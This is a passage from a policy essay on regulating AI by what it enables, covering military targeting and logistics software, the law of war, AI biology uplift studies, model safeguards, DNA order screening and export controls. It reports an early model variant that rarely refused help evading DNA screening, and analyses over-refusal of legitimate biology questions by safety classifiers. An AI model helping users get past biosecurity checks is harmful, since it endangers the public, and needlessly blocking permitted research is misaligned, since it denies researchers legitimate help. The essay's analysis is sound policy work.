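OQ complained to a regulator in October 2018 and had a judgment from Europe's highest court five years later. A person on a target list usually doesn't know they are on it, cannot correct a wrong phone number and may be dead before anyone looks into the case. The GDPR's rights to be heard and to contest a decision have no real equivalent in targeting, and its exception for consent makes no sense there. A lawyer or civilian harm adviser sometimes argues the civilian's side before an attack, but these officials work for the army.

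The professional's loyalties also differ. A doctor reviewing a recommendation acts for the patient. An analyst must protect civilians but is also trying to find the enemy, and may think it worse to reject a real target than to approve a false one. The possibility of review is therefore weaker protection in a headquarters than in a clinic, even if the displays are equally good.

Civil regulators can demand documents and fine companies, whereas armies keep their targeting records secret. Publishing the reasons for a recommendation could show the enemy how to avoid being targeted. But secrecy does not prevent the analyst from seeing the reasons, which is all the fourth American condition requires.

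Errors are also harder to discover in war. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have. After a strike, the army may have no one on the ground to check who was in the building, and the enemy may lie about it. A developer who trains or tests a recommender on past strikes may therefore be using records that list mistakes as successes.

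American medical law treats urgency as a reason to regulate software that gives advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, remains a medical device because the clinician has too little time to check its basis. Hospitals may still use such alarms, under the FDA's rules for devices. Applied to targeting, the same reasoning would regulate software most lightly when analysts have time to check it, and would require an army to test a program more rigorously the less time its staff have to question it. Software for a commander who faces incoming rockets and cannot read an explanation would therefore need stricter testing, though the shortage of time may at first seem another reason to keep civil rules away from armies.

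## How remote can a contribution be? Logistics and infrastructure

The tests from credit scoring, medicine and the AI Act mostly deal with advice about a particular person or thing, such as a borrower, a patient or a job applicant. A supply scheduler's output usually lists a unit, a quantity and a date, but no target. But armies can't fight for long without supplies, so legislators who classify systems by what they enable have to decide how remote a contribution can be and still carry responsibility.

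### What logistics AI does in practice

Some military programs forecast demand. *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) reports that the US Army gets about 90% of its maintenance parts from the Defense Logistics Agency, whose demand planning is only about 60% accurate. Some parts take two years to arrive, so a bad forecast can keep a vehicle out of service for that long. Better algorithms alone won't fix the forecasts. According to *Predictive sustainment* (2026), a call for proposals from the Army Applications Laboratory, units still report their fuel, ammunition and water late and by hand, so logisticians have to react to shortages instead of predicting them.

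Other programs predict breakdowns from sensor readings and repair records. The US Air Force uses such software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and is testing tools to identify the parts most likely to ground an F-16. But most of its AI maintenance work is still experimentation or market research, officials said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). The Pentagon's Monument program estimates which purchases would do most to keep weapons ready for use. But Patrick Kelleher, the official in charge of materiel readiness, said the armed forces had too few workers to carry out the planned repairs (Luckenbaugh, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*, 2026).

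Routing becomes harder when an enemy attacks supply lines. Garvey, Lwin and colleagues warn in *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* (2026) that US forces could not count on safe access to their depots in a Pacific war. General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, wants AI to help replace "vulnerable, predictable routing" with randomised "push" deliveries, sent before a unit asks for them. Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate the algorithms, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). The methods are often civilian. The US Army's *Sustainment Proactivity* proposes predicting convoy failures with the kind of machine learning that transport companies already use to predict delays.

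A system's autonomy is a poor guide to how remote its contribution is. Konkel (2026) reported in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency already has nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously. An agent that reordered bolts without waiting for approval would be more autonomous than a target recommender but much further from any attack.

The largest measured gain comes from shipbuilding. The US Navy reported that AI tools cut the time needed to plan a submarine schedule at General Dynamics Electric Boat from 160 hours to under ten minutes. That figure doesn't show whether the shipyard finished a submarine any sooner. Neither planning time nor forecast accuracy measures how many more attacks an army can make.

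### Ammunition for the front and ammunition for the port

The law of war already separates close contributions from distant ones, because it has to settle which civilians an army may attack. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that no treaty defines. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes that an act must meet three conditions:

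1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a warring party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
3. Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

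Direct causation matters most for logistics. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving an ammunition truck. Delivering ammunition to an active firing position at the front line would almost certainly be direct participation, because the delivery is part of the fighting. Driving it from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is too remote to count.

Whether a contribution is direct doesn't depend on how close it is to the harm in time or space. Someone who lays a mine causes harm directly even if it explodes months later, whereas a civilian who brings food to soldiers during a battle contributes only indirectly. It also doesn't depend on whether the army could have managed without the help. Food and weapons are indispensable, but supplying them is indirect because it only builds up the army's capacity to do harm. One of several lookouts at an ambush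 takes a direct part even if the others would have been enough.

The ICRC included coordinated operations because many people carry out a modern attack together. In a drone strike, different people may fly the aircraft, mark the target, control the missiles and relay orders. Few of them would cause any harm alone, but they all take a direct part. So do people who analyse tactical intelligence and send it to attacking forces. A civilian contractor who used a target recommender and passed its targets to an aircrew would therefore probably take a direct part, while one who forecast the next quarter's demand for shells would not.

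### Problems with counting causal steps

The number of steps depends partly on how someone describes the events. The ICRC's allowance for coordinated operations helps, but people can still disagree about what counts as one operation. A month-long offensive has a plan, a start date and a supply schedule, so an enemy could argue that shipping shells to a port was an integral part of it. The ICRC tries to prevent this argument by requiring the operation to be concrete and tactical.

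The experts it consulted agreed that workers in an ordinary ammunition factory don't take a direct part in hostilities, but disagreed about people who build improvised bombs for armed groups, whose work may be preparation for a particular attack. Some also doubted that the law could keep protecting a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War. The one-step rule ignores the size of a contribution, so it can protect that scientist and expose a lookout to attack.

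The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual calls for weighing the circumstances together rather than applying a fixed formula. One factor is whether an act effectively and substantially helps the enemy to keep fighting, which could expose more suppliers to attack. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article by a Marine Corps lawyer, compares the manual's approach with the ICRC's.

Whichever version a government prefers, it can apply the test to software only by analogy, because the test determines whom an army may attack. The ICRC had good reason to keep the test narrow, since nearly everyone in a country at war contributes something to the war, and a broader test would have exposed much of the population to attack. A broad rule on software might waste money or delay useful tools, but it would not make anyone a target. Legislators could therefore reasonably regulate some contributions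 that the ICRC calls indirect. The most useful idea they can borrow is the distinction between work on a particular operation and work that builds general capacity.

### The truck and its driver

In the ICRC's view, an ammunition truck is a lawful target even on its way to a port, but a civilian driving it there is not. An attacker may destroy the truck only after weighing the driver's probable death, and any other civilian harm, against the military advantage.

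An object becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC applies this rule to technology companies. Their property and employees are civilian by default, but an enemy may attack a data centre if a warring party's use of it meets both parts of the test.

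An army's supply-scheduling software could therefore help make the building that houses it a lawful target, even though the engineers inside would still be civilians. If a hospital used the same servers, an attack on them might also harm its patients. Even a government that saw no need to restrict military logistics software would have a good reason to keep it on separate servers.

### Whether a supply program needs a legal review

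Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A scheduler isn't a weapon, so the main question is whether it is a "means" of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) adopts a common definition of a means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability.

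Buchan concludes that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems need review because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decisions, but that software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate does not need review. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC similarly favours reviewing decision support that influences how forces use weapons, but they found that states had yet to address the issue systematically.

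An ordinary supply scheduler looks more like the navigation software. But Buchan also draws on a test of whether a system processes information used in the targeting process, so the scheduler could become a means of warfare if an army connected it to targeting. Under this test, the XVIII Airborne Corps's ammunition display would need a review once the corps had linked the display to its targeting application.

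States differ in what they review. Denmark reviews weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland would also consider a targeting sensor when reviewing the missile that depends on it. The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means and methods more generally. Israel has not joined either. Buchan lists it among the states known to conduct reviews, but an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* contrasts it with the United States on this point. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Extending the duty to logistics would achieve little in countries that don't yet review weapons.

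In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja list maintenance and logistics among the areas where militaries use AI, and point out that states must decide which applications to review. They suggest asking whether international law regulates any of a program's functions and, if so, whether the army can use the program lawfully. Whether it fits the treaty's wording would then matter less. A program that forecast demand for spare parts would raise few legal questions, but one that chose roads for ammunition trucks would raise more, because the trucks are lawful targets and civilians live along the roads.

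Buchan would also require a new review after a material change to a system. An army might buy a program to plan deliveries and later add a function that times attacks. A review of the upgrade could catch this function, which a review before the purchase would miss.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A supplier can also decide which remote contributions to refuse. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Storing a call can physically harm someone only if someone later acts on its contents.

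Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and said that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Smith said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for the unit but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

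Microsoft's terms ban the use itself, so the company had to find out how the unit was using its services, but not whether any recording had led to an air strike. Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation, so it searched its own financial records, internal documents and messages, which included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A rule that relied on cloud companies to notice misuse would therefore also need a way for outsiders to report it.

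Microsoft's withdrawal may have had little effect on the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* repeats these details from The Guardian, which received no response from Amazon or the Israeli military. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft ended its own contribution but not the surveillance. Stopping the surveillance would take a rule that binds every comparable supplier.

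### One routing program, three uses

Suppose a civilian contractor operates the same routing program on three consecutive days of a war. On Monday the contractor uses it to send flour to displaced families, and on Tuesday to plan an army's regular deliveries of fuel, food and shells from a port to its depots. On Wednesday an officer asks for a route that will bring rockets to a launcher in time for a dawn attack on a particular bridge.

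| Use | Does the contractor lose protection from attack? | May the enemy attack the server? | Does the program need a legal review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid | No | No, unless the army's use of it makes it a military objective | No |
| General resupply | No | Yes, if it contributes effectively to military action and its loss would give a definite advantage | Probably not, unless it also informs targeting |
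| Timing a strike | Yes, while working on the attack | Yes, on the same conditions | Probably, in states that review means of warfare |

Special duties on the supplier should start when the work serves a particular attack. For the strike on the bridge, the army should test the program as it would other targeting software, and record who used it and for what. For food aid, the ordinary rules on civilian software are enough.

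General resupply needs more care because a single route plan can cover both of the ICRC's truck journeys. If the program plans deliveries from the port to the depots and then on to guns that are already firing, the last few kilometres are part of the fighting, but the journey from the port is not. A regulator could therefore require an army to treat the program as targeting software when it schedules deliveries to units in action, without restricting its other work.

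This scale measures how close someone is to the fighting, so it can miss serious wrongs. The ICRC notes that interrupting a population's food supply may be illegal without being direct participation in hostilities. So rules about conduct, rather than this scale, have to cover an official who uses the program to starve a hostile district.

### What would justify rules on general resupply

A regulator who wanted to restrict general resupply software would first need evidence that supplies limit the number of attacks. Suppose a better schedule raises deliveries to an artillery unit from 200 shells a day to 260. If commanders would approve enough fire missions to use 300, the unit can fire 60 more shells a day. If they would approve only enough to use 180, the extra deliveries don't increase its fire. Army records of deliveries, remaining stocks and cancelled missions could show which case applies.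 Kelleher's account of repair crews suggests that the limit may often be something other than planning.

The regulator would then have to show that the extra shells caused harm that the law should prevent, because more shells may also help an army defend a town lawfully. The case for restrictions would be strongest if a foreign company supplied the scheduler to an army that repeatedly shelled civilians, and the army fired more when its deliveries improved. Even then, withholding the shells would probably work better than withholding the software, since the army could copy the software or use spreadsheets instead, but would find it harder to replace the shells.

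Choosing routes can endanger civilians more directly. An ammunition convoy remains a lawful target wherever it goes, so its route affects which civilians are nearby if the enemy attacks. The First Additional Protocol requires warring parties, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The randomised routing that Reed wants might protect convoys but send them through more towns.

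Testers could check this before an army used the software. They could plan the same 1,000 deliveries with the old and new software and compare how many people live within 200 metres of the routes. If the new software exposed many more people, the government could require the software to penalize routes through crowded streets, much as a civilian route planner can be set to avoid toll roads.

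## How much does AI assistance in biology add, and where can misuse be stopped?

Uplift studies can measure some of what an AI model adds in biology, whereas it is hard to measure how many attacks a supply scheduler makes possible. AI companies already use the results of such studies to decide which safeguards a new model needs, so classifying systems by what they enable is furthest advanced in biology. The case for classifying systems this way in biology depends on how much the models add and whether a government could stop misuse more cheaply at a later step.

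### Chat models and design tools

General chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT explain biology, plan work and suggest why an experiment failed. The main fear is that they could let people with little training do what only specialists could do before. Biological design tools need a trained user to set a sensible problem and judge the answer, so they are of little use to novices. But they could help a skilled team design something more dangerous than anything found in nature.

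A few large companies run the leading chat models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and close accounts. Universities and small companies build many of the biological design tools, and often publish the weights for anyone to download. A request to a design tool may also be just a DNA sequence, which reveals much less about the user's purpose than a conversation does.

A design tool can fall well below the European Union's computing threshold. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

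The distinction between chat models and biological design tools is becoming less clear, because general models can now write and run scientific software. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, one test compared it with specialised protein models at predicting how a virus's outer shell would behave. A rule for chat models may therefore have to cover what they can do with design tools as well as what they can explain.

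### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices, run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The models ran without safety filters, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

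Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with the models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

So few participants completed the tasks that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with the models ran from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

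These figures are out of date because they concern models from mid-2025, and a later analysis also changes how to read them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report how researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The researchers looked closely at a task that began with choices participants could make on a computer before touching any equipment.

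The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so wrong advice may explain a good part of the failure that had been attributed to lack of skill. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

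### Why written tests give a different answer

AI models already outperform most specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult practical questions, many with images, about working with viruses. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

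AI models also help novices on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models scored 0.277 on the virology test, and those with only the internet scored 0.051. Across all the study's written and computing tests, the models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI could therefore score slightly above the expert average on a written test, but Active Site's novices, who had different models and tasks, could hardly finish the laboratory work.

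One reason is that the expert who writes a test question has already described the problem in the right terms and included the relevant facts. A novice facing a cloudy flask may not know that the cloudiness matters, let alone how to describe it. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

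Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. If each of ten steps depends on separate advice that is right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the advice is right 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 60%. A model can do very well on single questions and still leave most users with at least one mistake. A small improvement in accuracy can also make a large difference to the whole project.

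Some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built from 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because everyday results are messier than the images in scientific papers.

Relying on this gap between written tests and laboratory work for long would be unwise. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Automation could weaken it further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. The demonstrations there don't show that a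 novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work, because they involved only DNA and similar molecules, and people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns.

### The planning trials of 2026

Anthropic also tests whether its models help people plan an attack, in trials that involve no laboratory work. For its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help with most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. All five teams used the model, so there was no comparison group to show how much worse they would have done without it. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though three people are too few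 for a reliable estimate of how much better.

Anthropic uses a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, to test whether a model can replace rare specialists. In June, six biologists each worked with an AI expert. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs with one. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. With only five or six teams each time, one unusually good team could account for the difference.

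Anthropic used new scenarios to assess Mythos 5.2 in November, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' opinions and graders' estimates are a poor substitute for a comparison with a group that attempts the same task without AI.

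Reviewers found that both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 produced overly optimistic plans, presented guesses as facts and were poor at finding new ideas. Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, which suggests that experts may gain more from such a model than novices do. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances. This finding is more serious than any from the Active Site trial, but it is a judgement based on planning exercises and written tests. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

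Recent models have not improved dramatically from one to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as highly capable in biology, but better than earlier models in some respects and worse in others, with no clear jump in capability.

### How test results become capability thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists otherwise needed to make a new kind of weapon.

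Anthropic isn't certain that its leading models pass CB-1 but treats them as if they do. It therefore runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and it controls who may be exempt from them. It also pays people to report ways around the safeguards and protects the models' weights from theft.

The evidence is harder to judge for CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, and kept the restrictions for Mythos 5.1, which also fell short. OpenAI has its own two levels, "High" and "Critical", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological capabilities separately for each.

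The weakness is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the threshold, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision pointed out that it depended on human-intensive evaluations, which are difficult for anyone else to repeat.

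Outside testers can prompt developers to strengthen a model's safeguards. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biology classifiers switched off and found that the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would have had some protection anyway, but the model's own refusals provide a second layer if a classifier fails.

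### SB 53, the EU code and federal policy

California has put part of this system into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

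SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source, so applying it means judging what the model adds to other sources, which is what uplift studies try to measure. But SB 53 doesn't set a threshold for how much assistance is too much. Each developer chooses its own, and the state can penalise it for ignoring its own framework.

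Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The risks that signatories must always assess include those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious users. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, report their assessments to the EU's AI Office and commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. That commitment goes further than SB 53, but under both, developers make the first judgement about what is acceptable.

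Congress has passed no comparable law on the biological capabilities of AI models. The clearest federal duty comes from the White House's November rule, which requires federally funded life scientists to order DNA from certified suppliers.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many sequences with dangerous ones, so a trained person reviews the matches. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether their institution exists and has a legitimate use for the material. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

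Screening orders works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. It can catch an order that began with a design tool running on someone's own computer, where no developer could have refused the request. Most customers never order anything that looks dangerous, so the checks rarely delay them. An order is also a better basis for judging purpose than a question to a chatbot, because the supplier knows exactly what the customer is buying and where it will go.

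Many large suppliers screened voluntarily before November, and the new policy gives others a reason to join them. But the policy applies only to buyers with federal funding, so a laboratory with only private funding can still buy from an uncertified supplier unless another law prevents it. Suppliers abroad face different rules or none.

Coverage is only one of the known gaps. Suppliers generally don't see one another's orders, so each may not know everything a customer is assembling. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which shifts the job of checking from the DNA supplier to the machine's maker. Some countries apply export controls to these machines. Checking orders also doesn't catch someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory.

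AI design tools also make screening harder, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new sequence with the same harmful function. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some screening programs had missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team worked with suppliers on a correction before publishing, and the corrected programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is encouraging, but screening software needs regular updates and tests.

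### Limiting what design tools can do

The developer of a design tool can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model performed poorly on such viruses. This protection doesn't require a classifier to detect users' intent, and it remains when someone downloads the model.

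Excluding data on certain viruses from a model's training may not limit the model permanently. Someone with the missing data, enough computing power and the right skills can train a published model further and restore some of the lost ability. Exclusion also takes that ability away from honest researchers, including those who want to design vaccines against the excluded viruses.

Managed access avoids part of this loss. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, checks who each user is, and records how they use the tool. A virologist at a known institute could then use abilities that the public version lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for its life-sciences model. Managed access must start before any weights are published, since nobody can recall the copies.

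Most design tools, such as a model that improves enzymes for washing powder, don't need restrictions like user vetting. A regulator could ask developers to test for a short list of dangerous abilities before publication, such as predicting changes that would make a virus spread more easily. It could then require data exclusion or managed access only for tools that have one of these abilities. Small academic groups would need outside help with the tests because few have biosecurity staff.

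### What the safeguards cost researchers

Fable 5 shows how much safeguards can restrict biologists. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a weaker model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions on average triggered any safeguard. That average can be low even if the safeguards severely affect a small group. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a safeguard, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

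In August Anthropic retrained its classifier to allow more harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model for biology, so patients and students could ask far more about test results or coursework. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

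Wrongful refusals are hard to avoid because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and stops 5% of the harmless ones will stop nine dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Cutting the wrongful refusals by 85% still leaves 7,500. Whether that many are justified depends on what the people who asked the nine dangerous questions could have learned elsewhere and how much harm they could have done with the answers, which is the calculation in the expected-harm formula.

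Since August, Fable 5's blocked questions have gone to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that Anthropic still treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Switching models mainly withholds the most advanced assistance, so protection against simpler misuse depends on Opus 5's safeguards.

Trusted access schemes let approved researchers do work that a model's safeguards would otherwise block. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Such schemes favour established institutions. A new company or a university in a poor country may find it harder to prove that its work is legitimate, and may also have the fewest specialists to ask instead. Verification also offers little protection against a government with a weapons programme. In June, Anthropic thought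 that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

To judge these schemes, regulators would need to know how many applicants each company rejects, how long approval takes and how often approved researchers still have requests refused. Companies could publish all three figures without revealing how their classifiers work.

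### A study that could decide between the model and the order

A better trial would use current models and include trained biologists as well as novices. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four conditions: the internet alone, the best downloadable model, a leading model with its public safeguards, or the same leading model without them. All participants would do harmless tasks under supervision. Comparing the results from the leading model without safeguards with those from the internet alone would show how much AI adds. Comparing the leading model's results with and without safeguards would show how much of that help the safeguards remove. The downloadable model's results would show how much help people could still get if the leading model refused them.

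If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in 2025, the trial would need about 320 people in each condition to detect a doubling of that rate, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could reduce that number by measuring progress through the stages instead of completion alone. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and starting work now on new designs for measuring how much AI helps experts. According to the paper, a lack of skilled staff is a greater obstacle than a lack of money.

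Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't translate directly into more outbreaks, because few people want to cause one and other obstacles remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be an alarming increase.

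Alongside the trial, testers would, with the authorities' agreement, place harmless test orders with certified and uncertified suppliers and record how many the suppliers stopped. Suppose there are 100 serious attempts at misuse, all of which need synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, and safeguards on AI models stop half of all attempts. If screening and safeguards work independently, the number of attempts that get through depends heavily on how many suppliers screen.

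| Share of orders that suppliers screen | Attempts that get through with screening alone | Attempts that get through with screening and model safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46 | 23 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 |

Model safeguards stop 23 further attempts when screening is patchy but only five when it is complete, and the burden on researchers is the same either way. If the trial also showed that downloadable models were nearly as helpful as the leading ones, safeguards on the leading models would stop far fewer than half of all attempts, and there would be a strong case for concentrating on orders. If leading models gave experts much more help than anything downloadable, and suppliers still missed many orders, a government should regulate both the leading models and the suppliers.

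For now, the case for putting universal screening first is stronger, because it works against users of every model and burdens few honest customers. Model safeguards are still worth having while screening is incomplete and the evidence on experts is so thin. They may also protect screening, because a model that could reliably help people get past suppliers' checks would weaken both defences. In a test of this ability, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so regulators will need a better one.

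## What happens when states control enabling technology?

Since the early Cold War, export-control officials have administered rules on tools that only make harm possible. The United States and its allies set up a committee called COCOM in that period to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and officials today license exports of valves, fermenters, hacking tools and AI chips. This record matters because critics of classifying AI systems by what they enable doubt that officials could administer such rules. It is good evidence about which wordings officials can apply, but weaker evidence about how much harm the controls prevent.

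### Lists, special design and end use

The simplest control is a list of items defined by measurable properties. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the main list of dual-use items. BIS's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* gives the example of an entry for valves that have a nominal size of at least 5 mm, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys of them. Such valves can handle the corrosive uranium gas in an enrichment plant, but the entry also covers valves that a chemical company wants for a harmless purpose. An inspector can apply the entry by measuring a valve and testing its metal, without asking about anyone's intentions, but it does not cover a 4.9 mm valve that is otherwise identical.

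No control list can describe every part of a fighter aircraft, so some entries cover anything "specially designed" for a listed item. COCOM's delegates used the phrase when they had difficulty defining exactly what they wanted to embargo, according to minutes quoted in *EAR specially designed definition*. They took it to mean equipment with only one purpose. On that reading, a manufacturer could exempt a part from control by finding one civilian use for it.

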